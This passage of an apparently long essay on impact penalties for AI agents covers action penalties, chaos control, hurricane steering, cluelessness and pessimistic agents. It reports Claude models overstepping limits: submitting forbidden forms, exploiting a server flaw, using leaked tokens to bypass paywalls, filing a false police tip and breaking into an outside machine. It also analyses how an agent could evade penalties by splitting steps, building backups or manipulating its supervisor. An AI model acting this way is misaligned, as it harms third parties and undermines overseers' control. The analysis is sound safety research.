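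### Penalties that need no forecast

Designers can avoid forecasting by penalizing specific actions. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) does this for agents that might make phone calls or manage computers for someone. A fixed rule uses only the current state and the agent's next action. If the action is on the forbidden list, such as deleting a database or calling someone before completing a required step, the agent loses a set number of points. Applying the rule doesn't require predicting what the action will cause or what would have happened otherwise, so it needs neither a world model nor a baseline.

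The penalty also gives the agent something to learn from when it can't yet do its task. In the training method that Li and Shi used, a model attempts the same task several times, and training makes the actions in its better attempts more likely. Without the penalty, if every attempt fails, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. With the penalty, an attempt that fails without deleting anything important scores higher than one that fails and wipes a disk.

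On TerminalBench, a benchmark in which the agent types real commands into a computer, Qwen3-4B committed an average of 3.71 violations per episode when trained only to succeed, but 0.66 when the penalty was added. With the penalty, it took about 13 productive actions per episode instead of 4, so it did not become passive. Violations per productive action fell from about 0.9 to 0.05.

However, the model solved only about 10% of the tasks with the penalty and 12% without it, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a more capable agent would have to solve fewer tasks to avoid destructive commands. Simpler simulated tasks provide better evidence. In those, agents trained with the full method almost always followed the rules and still did their jobs.

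Without a reward for success, agents trained with the penalty learned to do nothing and failed every task. Armstrong and Levinstein's agent has the same problem when μ is too large. Li and Shi solved this in their agents by keeping success as the main reward, rewarding compliance with a rule as well as penalizing violations, and showing the model a few examples of good behavior at the start of training. They also advise penalizing only definite actions, not a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid unproductive steps by doing nothing.

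A penalty of this kind ignores butterfly effects, so the weather can't saturate it. But someone has to write the list of forbidden actions, and impact penalties were supposed to make such lists unnecessary. Bob's harmful edits would probably not be on the list. He changes a file he owns with an ordinary command, and the same edit does no harm in the twin task. A rule based only on the edit would have to forbid both or allow both. The designers could add a record of which services depend on which files, but they would then be doing the forecasting themselves, in advance, and the penalty would not cover any dependency they had overlooked.

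### Claude's actions on real websites

In simulated offices and code, the experimenters decide which side effects are possible, but agents on the internet can affect things that nobody planned to test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what the company's Claude models did on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The models submitted forms they shouldn't have, ran commands on somebody else's server, and got around fees and technical limits. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

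According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. This was plainly a failure of prediction, so a penalty on predictable impact would have done little to stop it, just as such a penalty did little to stop the robot that underestimated the danger to the fish.

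In the best-known case, the same model was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On July 18, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the form for tips. It wrote that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. Anthropic thought the model was making up sample text and not trying to deceive anyone.

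It is easy to predict that a tip form will send tips to the police, so the model either didn't account for where its text would go or submitted it anyway. It would have been harder to predict that the tip would be blocked. *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that, according to the police, the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The spam filter limited the harm without any help from the model. If the tip had got through, investigators might have spent days looking for a person who didn't exist.

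In most of the other cases, the models seem to have foreseen the immediate results well enough. Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error while using a university's online analysis tool. It found a script on the server that would return any file, used it to read the script's code, and found a flaw that let the model run commands. It then finished its calculations. Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in a settings file that a county or town map sends to every visitor's browser, and used them to get data that the local government charges for. Several models used link-shortening services to get around a limit on the length of web addresses that Anthropic had set partly to block attacks.

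Anthropic calls most of this behavior "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Many of the tasks were unclear or impossible. In the most widely reported case, a researcher at the company was using Claude to collect public statistics. Without being asked, the model requested a token that let it query a state's dashboard without paying. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Bypassed Georgia Vote Data Paywall Without Human Authorisation* identified the data as vote counts from Georgia. Anthropic said the model had not entered the voter registration system or changed any records.

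Better foresight would not have prevented these actions, and an impact penalty might not have either. Reading the vote counts changed almost nothing except that Georgia didn't collect a fee, so R would have been close to zero under nearly any measure of change, even with a perfect forecast. The action was wrong because the model didn't have permission to take it. An impact penalty can discourage an agent from altering a state's records, but a separate rule is needed to keep it from reading records it hasn't paid for.

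Anthropic's response also relied mainly on restrictions. It cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its monitoring works, and it added measures that detect and block actions like these. The new measures stopped every reported case when Anthropic tested them, but the test was fairly easy because Anthropic already knew what to look for. Anthropic is also addressing the models' willingness to get around restrictions by repairing or removing training environments that encourage Claude to do so.

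### Mistaking a real target for a test

The October cases were mild compared with four earlier ones, in which Claude models gained access to other organizations' computers during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected to the open internet. They also lacked the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released models. The company later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

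The oldest incident, from January 2026, shows that an agent can correctly predict the direct results of its actions and still be wrong about what matters. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its intended target by giving it a duplicate network address, which made the task impossible. The model tried to quit eight times but had no way to do so, then looked for other ways to finish. It found a machine belonging to an unrelated organization, took a password from a file, gained administrator access and changed the machine's settings to make access easier.

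The model was right that the password would work, but it wrongly thought the machine was part of the exercise. It considered that the machine might belong to an outsider in only 1% of its reasoning blocks. When Anthropic later questioned it repeatedly about the incident, it answered 79% of the time that someone had built the machine for the exercise, and otherwise that the machine was real but still part of the exercise. A penalty based on this model's beliefs would have counted breaking into the machine as harming nobody.

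The testers' false description may partly excuse the model's error, but reaching the internet was evidence that the description was wrong, and the model took little notice of it. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames such incidents partly on its own security and also names two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Motivated reasoning makes it hard to separate poor foresight from poor restraint. An agent intent on finishing a task may come to believe whatever would make finishing acceptable, and its forecasts will then be least reliable where an impact penalty most depends on them.

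## Can an agent exploit chaos or its own ignorance?

Most of the harm that Claude and the coding agents did was easy to foresee. A more capable agent might instead act through consequences that a penalty on predictable impact doesn't cover. It could steer a chaotic system toward a result that looks like bad luck, or avoid learning what its actions do.

### Hurricanes on purpose

Filan describes a second version of the data center problem that tests for deliberate steering. Almost anything the AI does will eventually change where hurricanes strike. It can do nothing. It can cool the building normally, in which case some hurricanes end up hitting empty land. Or it can direct hurricanes at industrial countries, which then emit less greenhouse gas, making the building easier to cool. The number of hurricanes is about the same in every case. We want the AI to cool the building normally.

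An outcome distance barely separates normal cooling from an attack, since both change the path of practically every storm. A distribution distance separates them better because it compares the probabilities of futures. The AI would direct hurricanes at industry only if it expected to earn more that way, which requires its world model to give such a strike a higher probability with the plan than without it. A distribution distance measures that difference. The AI therefore can't expect to steer a storm whose path its own model treats as unpredictable.

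Let B be the most that hurricanes could add to the AI's reward, and let R be the total variation distance for where they strike. The AI can expect to gain at most BR by steering them. The penalty is μR, so the AI never gains overall from steering if μ is greater than B. For example, suppose that a strike on a certain port would earn the AI one extra point, and that the AI can raise the chance of a strike from 2% to 90%. Its expected gain is 0.88, and R is also 0.88, so the plan is a net loss for any μ above 1. If the AI sends the storm somewhere unknown, the chance of a strike on the port stays at 2%, and the AI neither gains nor loses. Designers have to leave the data center's temperature off the list of variables the penalty covers, because otherwise the same inequality would stop the AI from cooling it.

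This argument also counts against stories in which an AI says one carefully chosen thing to its keeper to set off a long chain of accidents that ends in catastrophe. AI Impacts argues that no intelligence could plan such a chain, because chaos would make some link in it unpredictable. Even small uncertainties can quickly remove the ability to steer. Suppose a hurricane hits a port whenever an odd number of switches is on. Flipping one switch always changes whether the hurricane hits, but if the AI is only 99% confident in the position of each of the others, its forecast is right 57% of the time with 100 switches and hardly more than half the time with 500.

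### Can small pushes control a chaotic system?

An agent that keeps measuring and correcting a chaotic system can control it without predicting far ahead. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) explained in *Controlling Chaos* how to do this with very small adjustments. A chaotic system passes close to many repeating patterns, but it never settles into one because they are all unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point. The controller picks one pattern, waits until the system comes near it, and then makes a small adjustment each cycle to keep it there. It can work out the adjustments from past measurements, without knowing the system's equations.

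They tested the method on a chaotic formula with two variables. The smaller the adjustments they allowed, the longer they had to wait on average before control took hold. Adding random noise occasionally knocked the system out of the pattern, and it then moved chaotically until control took hold again. They also pointed out that chaos can be an advantage, because small adjustments can select any of a large number of different patterns in a chaotic system but change the behavior only slightly in one that isn't chaotic.

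In the logistic map, x = 0.75 is a pattern of this kind, since the map sends 0.75 to itself. Suppose an agent can move x by at most 0.001. To put x at 0.75, it has to wait until x comes within 0.001 of that value by chance, which takes about 680 steps on average. Nobody can predict at the start when this will happen or what path x will take, but the agent can be almost certain that x will be at 0.75 after 10,000 steps. Without the agent, the chance of finding x within 0.001 of 0.75 at any given step is about 0.15%. The plan therefore has a very large predictable impact.

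Weather researchers have tried similar methods on Lorenz's equations. *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor* (Miyoshi and Sun, 2022) used his 1963 system of three equations, whose state traces two loops shaped like a butterfly's wings and switches between them at irregular times. The controller had to keep the state on one wing, using only a noisy measurement every eight steps. After each measurement it ran three forecasts, and if any switched wings, it gave the system a slight push at every step until the next measurement. It chose the direction of the push by comparing a forecast that switched with one that didn't.

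The state stayed on its wing for 8,000 steps in 39 of 40 trials when forecasts were about four loops long and pushes were 0.05, or 3.5% of the typical measurement error. Pushes of 0.02 succeeded in only 2 trials and pushes of 0.5 in 21. Random pushes did not work, and the controller rarely succeeded when its forecasts covered less than two and a half loops. In *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023) later used small pushes to avoid extreme events in a larger system.

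A small push needs time to grow into a large effect. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) found that a controller of Lorenz's three equations needs larger pushes when it plans less far ahead. Kerry Emanuel, an atmospheric scientist at MIT, describes the same trade-off for real storms in Gizmodo's *Wild New Study Claims We Can Nudge Hurricanes Away From Land*. The less energy people put into the atmosphere, the earlier they have to act, and the less predictable the outcome. He was commenting on simulations of Hurricane Sandy, which devastated New York and New Jersey in 2012. In the simulations, small disturbances a week before landfall moved the storm's track by about 200 miles, which spared New Jersey but brought the storm dangerously close to Nantucket. The simulations used Aurora, one of the machine-learning models in which Selz and Craig found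 that tiny differences grow too slowly, so the results may be a poor guide to what a small push would do.

This trade-off helps a penalty on predictable impact, because an agent can't get a reliable result from a tiny early push. It has to push hard or keep correcting to be confident of hitting the port.

### Hurricane Fiona's other track

Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, looked for small changes to the weather that would have turned an ordinary hurricane into a disaster. They studied Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in September 2022 and came ashore in Nova Scotia. They started from the reconstructed weather of September 22 and used NeuralGCM, a model that combines equations of air motion with machine learning. Their program repeated a two-day forecast 1,000 times, each time slightly adjusting the starting weather to lower the pressure near where Hurricane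 Sandy had come ashore. A penalty on large adjustments kept the changes small.

In the final version, Fiona stayed close to its old track for a day and a half, then turned sharply west toward the mid-Atlantic coast. Its central pressure fell to 919 hectopascals, compared with 940 for Sandy. Lower pressure generally means a stronger storm. The changes that mattered most were to a dip in the jet stream, which then merged with the hurricane. The same method produced storms stronger than Sandy from four other hurricanes. When Hakim and Agrawal instead made 1,000 sets of random changes of similar size, none produced a storm remotely like the one in the final version.

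These simulations don't show that anyone could steer a real hurricane. The model's cells are about 300 kilometers wide, far too coarse to represent a hurricane's core. Without any changes, it put Fiona's pressure at 976 hectopascals when the real storm was near 930. Finer versions of the model did reproduce the altered storm in almost the same place, at 929 hectopascals. But the changes were spread over a large part of the atmosphere, and no existing machine could make them. The method also treats the starting weather as exactly known, and Hakim and Agrawal can't say how probable such a storm is.

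Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, tested a controller that had only imperfect knowledge of an idealized cyclone. Every hour for 72 hours, it used noisy observations to forecast the cyclone one hour ahead, then removed some water vapor near the sea surface, about 250 kilometers from the storm's center. The cyclone weakened in every version of the experiment except the one that confined the changes to the smallest areas. Each change could cover less than 1,000 square kilometers, compared with about 100,000 for an earlier proposal to cool the ocean. But the controller had to cut evaporation in those areas by a quarter to a half, and nobody has shown how to do that on a real ocean, in a different place every hour.

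### How steering could escape the penalty

A distribution distance covers only the variables on its list. If the list includes the number of hurricanes but not where they strike, the AI gets no penalty for directing them at a port. A list that does include the port may still give it too little weight. Suppose R is the average change in probability over 1,000 variables. Normal cooling scores 9 and has an R of 0.01, while the attack cools the building just as well and scores an extra 0.88. If a strike changes only the port's variable, the attack adds 0.00088 to R. Deterring it would take a μ above 1,000, but normal cooling stops being worthwhile once μ passes 900, so no μ makes the AI cool the building normally. The diverse variables that Armstrong and Levinstein propose would help, because a ruined port would also affect shipping, prices and electricity use. If 50 of the variables change as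 much as the port's, any μ above 20 deters the attack.

An agent could also divide its steering into steps too small to count. Designers might tell it to ignore changes in probability below 0.01, because an estimate from 1,000 simulated futures is often off by more than that. The agent could then raise the chance of a strike from 2% to 90% in 176 steps of 0.005 without any penalty. Plotkin (2019), in *Maximizing Simulated Tropical Cyclone Intensity With Action Minimization*, computed a series of disturbances, each "indistinguishable from noise", that together intensified a simulated cyclone. In Miyoshi and Sun's experiment, many pushes failed to prevent the switch the controller had forecast, but control was much less reliable without them. The agent should therefore add up small changes before deciding whether to ignore them.

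Several agents could also share the steps. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact together. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the others' existence and output, but they call this a patch for one problem, and others may remain.

Feedback control seems even harder to catch, because the stepwise inaction baseline assumes that the agent stops after each action. Suppose the AI corrects a storm's path every hour for the last 72 hours before landfall, raising the chance of a strike from 2% to 90%. Each correction adds only about 1.2 percentage points if the AI then does nothing, so no single correction looks serious. But if the AI adds up all the penalties, the total is on average at least the effect of the whole plan. Between corrections, the weather may turn out better or worse for the AI than it forecast, but these surprises don't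 change the chance of a strike on average, so the corrections must account for the entire rise.

This works only if every projection reaches as far as landfall. If each one covers 24 hours, the corrections of the first two days add no penalty, and only about 0.29 of the 0.88 counts. The AI could also build a backup system that would take over the steering whenever the AI stopped. The AI's own corrections would then make no difference to the forecast. The penalty would count the whole attack when the AI builds the backup, but only if the projection is long enough.

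### The deciding voter's breakfast

The AI in the hurricane case wants the storm to strike, whereas the AI cook in Armstrong and Levinstein's close election only wants to make a good breakfast. In Filan's version, the deciding voter, Charlie, would eat apricots and vote for Alice if the AI weren't there. Charlie would prefer biscuits, but would vote for Bob after eating them. Armstrong and Levinstein would let the AI serve the biscuits when the vote is this close, but Filan isn't so sure, because an AI allowed to settle many close calls could have too much influence over important features of the world.

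A penalty on predictable impact allows the biscuits only if the cook can't foresee their effect on the vote. A cook that foresees this effect gets a large penalty even if it would serve the biscuits only because Charlie likes them, since the formula has no term for the agent's intentions.

Filan's worry applies most clearly to an AI with slight foresight and many customers. Suppose it cooks for the deciding voter in each of 1,000 tied elections and can raise its favored candidate's chance of winning each one from 50% to 52%. Its favored candidates will win about 20 more elections, but no single result becomes much more probable. If R is the average change in probability, it is only 0.02. The total variation distance across all the results is about 0.47, which reveals the influence, but this measure also saturates when an agent foresees many slight, harmless effects.

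Armstrong suggested a variation in which the AI can cook a "mega-breakfast" that nobody else could make. Charlie will vote for Meg after the mega-breakfast and for Norman after a normal one. Filan's instinct is that the AI should make the normal breakfast, and he thinks this supports serving apricots in the original case. Another cook might easily have served biscuits, but only the AI could have made the mega-breakfast, so its effect on the vote is harder to dismiss as one of many possible accidents. A distribution distance treats the two cases alike if the AI's forecasts are the same.

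### Poison with unknown victims

A penalty that counts only foreseeable effects can still cover releasing a poison when the agent doesn't know who will be hurt, because the agent can foresee the number of victims. Suppose a chemical will kill one in 10,000 of a city's million residents within a week. Each resident's chance of dying rises by only 0.0001, so a penalty that averages over individual residents is close to zero. But the agent can predict about 100 extra deaths, give or take 10. If about 170 residents die in a normal week, the total variation distance between the distributions of weekly deaths with and without the chemical is above 0.99.

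A slow poison is harder to detect. Suppose the 100 deaths are from cancer and occur over several decades, during which 200,000 residents would die of cancer anyway, give or take 400. The poison shifts the total by only a quarter of its normal variation, so the total variation distance is about 0.1. If the agent is also unsure of the normal cancer rate by 1%, the distance falls to 0.02. The agent still expects the poison to kill 100 people, but total variation is small because it measures how easily someone could distinguish the futures with and without the poison. The earth mover's distance, which depends on how far the total moves, is about 100 deaths in every case. Answering the poison objection therefore requires both a variable for the number of deaths and a distance that accounts for the size of the change.

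### When does it pay not to know?

An agent could also avoid finding out that a substance is poisonous. Whether this lowers its penalty depends on what it might learn. Suppose μ is 10 for the robot with the solvent, and one drain in 68 leads to a stream, where the solvent would raise the chance that the fish die by 0.68. If the robot pours without asking, R is 0.01 and it scores 9.9. If it calls the water company first, 67 times out of 68 it will learn that the drain is harmless and score 10. Otherwise it will use the collection point and score 9. Its average score after calling is 9.985, which is 0.085 higher than if it doesn't ask. The robot therefore has no reason to avoid finding out where the drain leads, but it won't call if the effort would lower its score by more than 0.085.

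An agent does benefit from ignorance when an effect could go either way. Suppose an AI manages a dam above a town during a flood. Opening a gate earns 10 and leaving it closed earns 9. The AI knows that one of these choices will flood the town and the other will keep it dry, but it doesn't know which. As far as it can tell, the town has a 50% chance of flooding whatever it does, so opening the gate has no predictable impact and scores 10. If the AI looks at a map, it will know whether opening the gate destroys the town or saves it. Either way, opening the gate now changes the probability of a flood by 1 and incurs a penalty of 10, so the AI leaves it closed and scores 9, which is less than it would have scored without the map.

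Penalizing only harmful changes doesn't solve this. After looking at the map, the AI would open the gate if that saved the town and leave it closed otherwise. Its average score would be 9.5, still less than the 10 it gets by not looking. An AI that valued the town would look, but an impact penalty gives no credit for preventing a flood.

The problem arises because opposite effects cancel while the agent is ignorant and stop canceling when it learns more. The same cancellation keeps butterfly effects out of the penalty, so designers can't simply remove it. They could instead base the penalty on what the agent would have known after a reasonable inquiry, much as courts hold people responsible for what they should have known. Butterfly effects would still not count, because no inquiry could reveal them. But someone would have to decide which inquiries are reasonable, and if the agent never looks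 at the map, someone else would have to look at it to compute the penalty.

### Making the world easier to control

An impact penalty can also give an agent a reason to take control of its surroundings. In one thought experiment, an AI's answer to a question makes the reader sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI works this out and destroys Florida itself, imitating the hurricane as closely as it can, so that the world matches what it would have been if the AI had done nothing.

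An outcome distance gives the AI a motive like this for every butterfly effect. The AI might set up a system to control the weather so that its later actions no longer disturb the weather. Holding the weather to its original course would probably be an endless task. *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems* (2026) finds it impossible to keep a system like the weather on a single preset path. It recommends changing the target from time to time and choosing targets that differ from the natural course only in the region of interest.

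A distribution distance removes this motive and can result in a large penalty for regulating the weather. Suppose the temperature in a town on a given date has a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and the AI keeps it at the average every year. The earth mover's distance is then 4 degrees, four times as large as for a permanent cooling of 1 degree.

The AI still has a motive to cancel effects that it can foresee. Suppose an AI has to paint a car pink. It can easily predict that the owner will notice and tell other people. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the AI can lower its penalty by tricking the owner into thinking that the color hasn't changed. The stepwise baseline discourages this because the trick incurs a penalty of its own.

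An AI might also want to control people's instructions. Suppose it gets a new task every day and expects tomorrow's to require large changes to the world. It could lower its future penalties by persuading its supervisor tonight to ask for something smaller. The stepwise penalty for the conversation may be small, since the new instructions change little if the AI then does nothing. If designers made the AI ignore the penalties of later tasks, it would have no reason to manipulate the supervisor or regulate the weather in advance. But it would also have no reason to avoid building a backup today that hides its impact tomorrow.

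### Weaker models, or a view of the agent's aims

Krakovna shared the concern that an agent might cause butterfly effects on purpose if it isn't penalized for them. The easiest remedy she saw was to limit how well the agent can model the effects of its actions. This would also make the agent less useful and, as Lindner and colleagues objected, less able to avoid harm. Limiting only its knowledge of the weather would impair it less, but designers would have to know in advance which systems an agent might try to steer.

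Filan was more interested in tools for looking inside an AI to detect when it is deliberately optimizing some part of the world it shouldn't care about, such as which people will exist in the future. Such tools could distinguish a cook that wants Bob to win from one that wants to please Charlie, even if both make the same forecasts. Filan thought building them might require several philosophical advances, including a better account of what it means for a thought to be about something.

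Designers could also use the forecasts to decide what an AI must ask about, without relying on the penalty to stop it. Before acting, the AI would list the probability changes it expects, largest first. A strike on the port, at 2% without the plan and 90% with it, would be near the top, and a person could reject the plan even if no one had chosen the right μ. But an agent that foresees thousands of harmless changes would produce a very long list, and one that hadn't looked at the map would have nothing to report about the town.

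## What can be done about harm that the agent does not foresee?

A penalty on predictable impact does not cover a storm that a footstep may eventually cause, or the deaths of fish when a robot wrongly believes its solvent is almost harmless. Ignoring the storm may be reasonable, but preventing the fish deaths requires some other safeguard.

### When do unknown effects cancel out?

Philosophers have long argued about unforeseeable effects for reasons unrelated to AI. According to consequentialism, whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. James Lenman objected in 2000 that we cannot foresee most of an act's consequences, so consequentialists have almost no idea which acts are right. Philosophers call this problem *cluelessness*, and Naiff and Goel cite Hilary Greaves's work on it in their review.

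*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) divides the problem into simple and complex cases. In a simple case, we have no evidence that the unknown effects favor one option over another. Driving to the supermarket today might lead to a disaster in 200 years, but so might staying at home, and we know of nothing that makes either more likely. Greaves argues that we can then treat the possibilities as equally probable, so they cancel out and we can decide based on the effects we foresee. In a complex case, we have evidence on both sides and no clear way to weigh it. For example, saving children's lives may change the size of the next generation, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would make people better off and that it would make them worse off.

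*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) replies that the distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. For the weather, though, there is a physical reason to assign equal probabilities, in addition to the lack of evidence. The atmosphere mixes, so we should expect storms about as often after a footstep as after standing still.

A distribution distance also lets unknown effects cancel in complex cases, where this is much harder to justify. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to spray a pesticide in a valley whose bees have a 50% chance of declining if it does nothing. The pesticide might either poison the bees, raising the chance to 90%, or kill a parasite of bees, lowering it to 10%. If the agent finds these two theories equally likely, its estimate is 50% whether or not it sprays, so spraying has no predictable impact on the bees. But spraying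 matters a great deal under both theories, and a small trial could show which is right.

### The Paralysis Argument

Consequentialists can treat unknown effects as cancelling out because they give equal weight to a death caused and a death prevented. Many other people think doing harm is worse than allowing it. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue that these people are committed to doing as little as possible with their lives. They consider this conclusion absurd and argue that it counts against the usual form of such views.

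Like the example of the lifted finger, the argument relies on how easily small changes affect who is conceived. A drive to the supermarket slightly delays other people, and a delay of a few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilizes an egg. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an act has probably changed who is born once it has affected a total of 700,000 days of people's lives in any way. Everything the new people do is then an indirect effect of the drive, including fatal car accidents that would not otherwise have happened. The drive also prevents accidents, and over time the numbers caused and prevented may each reach the thousands or even millions. The argument doesn't depend on chaos theory, which MacAskill and Mogensen call a red herring. They point out that systems without chaos can also be sensitive to small differences, and that chaotic systems can be surprisingly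 robust on a large scale.

The next premises are about how to weigh these deaths:

- Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing the same harm.
- Reasons against doing harm are also stronger than reasons for providing an equal benefit. Most people think it would be wrong to run over one person on the way to rescuing five others from the tide.
- Providing a benefit yourself is no better than letting someone else provide it. If you could save one person with a vial of medicine that somebody else could use to save five, you should let them have it.
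- We have no more reason to expect unforeseen harm if we act than if we stay still.

Suppose that a death you cause counts as −2, a death you allow as −1, and a life saved as +1, whoever saves it. If the drive causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000, it scores −2,000 + 1,000, or −1,000. If you stay at home, you allow the 1,000 deaths that the drive would have prevented, but the 1,000 people it would have killed live, so the score is −1,000 + 1,000, or 0. The benefit of getting the groceries is too small to make up the difference. MacAskill and Mogensen think even the foreseeable benefit of saving a child's life is too small, because the child's later effects on other people are so much larger.

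An agent that is penalized for every effect is in the same position as the person in the argument, or a worse one. Whatever happens in its inaction baseline adds nothing to R, so the penalty treats those outcomes like harms the person merely allows. An outcome distance also counts each life saved as a change, just like each death, whereas the person gets at least some credit for the lives saved. The drive would therefore have an R of 2,000, and staying at home an R of 0.

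### Which replies help an impact penalty?

Lenman himself replied to cluelessness by arguing that effects which even an ideally conscientious person couldn't foresee are normally of no moral concern. MacAskill and Mogensen object that no sensible line separates foreseeable from unforeseeable effects. If the line is a fixed probability, it would let someone press a button that has slightly less than that chance of killing one person, and would still let them press it after learning that the same chance applies to a million people. A penalty that ignores every change in probability below 0.01 has this defect. Predictable impact doesn't need such a line, because a small change in probability can add a small amount to the penalty. If the penalty uses an earth mover's distance over the number of deaths, a million deaths add a million times as much as one.

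Another reply is that the drive is fair to everyone. As far as anyone can tell beforehand, no particular person is more likely to suffer from it than to benefit, and the driver gets the groceries. The reasoning for restricting impact penalties to predictable consequences is similar. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the example of a town considering an ambulance driven by an AI, which will run over a pedestrian whenever that is the only way to save a larger number of patients on board. Everyone in the town has a better chance of survival with the ambulance, but MacAskill and Mogensen think it would be wrong for the town to use it.

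One can agree about the ambulance and still ignore the drive's distant effects. The ambulance predictably makes it more likely that pedestrians will be run over, whereas the drive's distant effects don't make any kind of death more likely. One can also agree about another case that they consider closely analogous to everyday life, in which you earn a dollar by rolling magic dice that will either save a life or kill someone. If you don't roll, the person whom the dice might have saved will die. If you do, either nobody or two people will die. A distribution distance over the number of deaths is therefore large for rolling the dice, but almost zero for the long-term effects of the drive.

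MacAskill and Mogensen also reject several replies about what counts as doing harm. One reply is that other people's choices come between the drive and the accidents, but they note that someone who sells weapons to a murderous dictator also acts through other people. Staying still can sometimes do harm too, as when an earthquake throws you on top of someone who will suffocate unless you move. They admit they aren't sure what makes this case special, so they aren't completely confident that the argument requires sitting still. An AI agent's designers settle the question by choosing an action that counts as doing nothing.

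The reply they find most promising is to act for the sake of the distant future, for example by working to prevent a pandemic that could cause human extinction. The expected benefits may then be large enough to outweigh the unforeseen harms. But this permits only actions that serve that purpose, so a person would have to devote their whole life to it. An agent whose penalty has reached its maximum can escape paralysis in a similar but much more dangerous way, by following any plan whose reward exceeds that maximum.

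So ignoring unforeseeable harm seems justified when no inquiry could have shown which action would cause it, but in the solvent and pesticide cases an inquiry could have shown this.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

If an agent averages over its theories about the pesticide, the danger to the bees disappears from its estimate. The agent could instead plan for the worst plausible theory. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealized agent that does this. It starts with a long list of possible world models and updates the probability of each as evidence comes in. At every step, it selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

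Suppose the robot gives a 97% probability to a model in which pouring the solvent earns 10, and 3% to a model in which pouring ruins the stream and earns 0. Using the collection point earns 9 in both. An ordinary agent expects 9.7 from pouring, so it pours. A pessimistic agent with β at 0.95 also pours, because the first model alone covers enough of the probability. With β at 0.99, the agent has to include both models, so the worst case for pouring is 0 and the agent uses the collection point.

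An agent like this would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, such as a human, who can choose an action for it. The agent asks the mentor when it estimates that the mentor might do considerably better than its own cautious plan, or when that plan could get no reward. They prove that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the probability of it asking falls toward zero.

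Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event, imagine a "doom model" that matches the true world exactly until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as the event hasn't happened, no evidence can count against the doom model relative to the true one. If β is high enough, the doom model therefore stays among those the agent considers, and the agent avoids the event. The probability that the agent is ever the one to cause the event for the first time is at most

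(1 − β) / w

where w is the doom model's initial probability. The designers don't have to describe the event, or even think of it.

The guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If w is one in a million, reducing the probability to 1% requires a β of 0.99999999. Letting the mentor act for a while before the agent takes over would help, because the true model and its doomed versions would gain probability as other models failed. Cohen and Hutter also mention 2003 experiments by Chris Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

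Butterfly effects need not stop this agent from acting, because it compares the worst cases of different plans. Among plausible models, the worst weather after a footstep is about as bad as the worst weather without one. But if nobody has ever taken a step, the mentor may have to take one before the agent will.

The proof assumes that the agent's list includes the true world and that the agent can do calculations far beyond any real computer. The agent is also only as safe as its mentor, who might pour the solvent down the drain without knowing where it goes. The proof doesn't cover harm that has happened before, so after one stream has lost its fish, its guarantee no longer applies to the loss of fish in general.

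The result also doesn't rule out gradual harm, because it limits only who takes the step that first causes an event. An agent could nearly empty a reservoir by watering a garden many times, and the mentor's next ordinary watering would empty it. In an example from the paper, a mentor chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, and one action gives twice as much reward as the other. However pessimistic the agent is, in the long run it takes the action with the higher reward more than half the time. This overall pattern is not one the mentor would produce, even though the mentor might have taken each individual action.

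### Bounds on the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply similar caution to a separate check that approves or rejects another agent's actions. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' estimates of the risk may overrule the one who correctly predicts harm, whereas the highest estimate is at least as high as the true risk.

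Some theories fit the evidence better than others, so the check leaves out the least plausible. It ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction k of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let p be the probability of the true theory before any evidence. Bengio and colleagues prove that if k is less than δp, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest risk estimate among the remaining theories is at least the true risk for every action the agent considers, at every time.

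Suppose the check has three theories about where a drain leads:

| Theory | Probability | Chance that solvent kills the fish |
|---|---|---|
| Modern treatment plant | 60% | 2% |
| Old treatment plant | 30% | 5% |
| Stream | 10% | 70% |

The average risk is 9.7%, so a check that rejects risks above 20% would allow the robot to pour if it used the average. With k at 0.05, the check keeps all three theories, so the bound is 70% and the check rejects pouring. With k at 0.2, the check drops the stream theory, so the bound falls to 5% and the check allows pouring.

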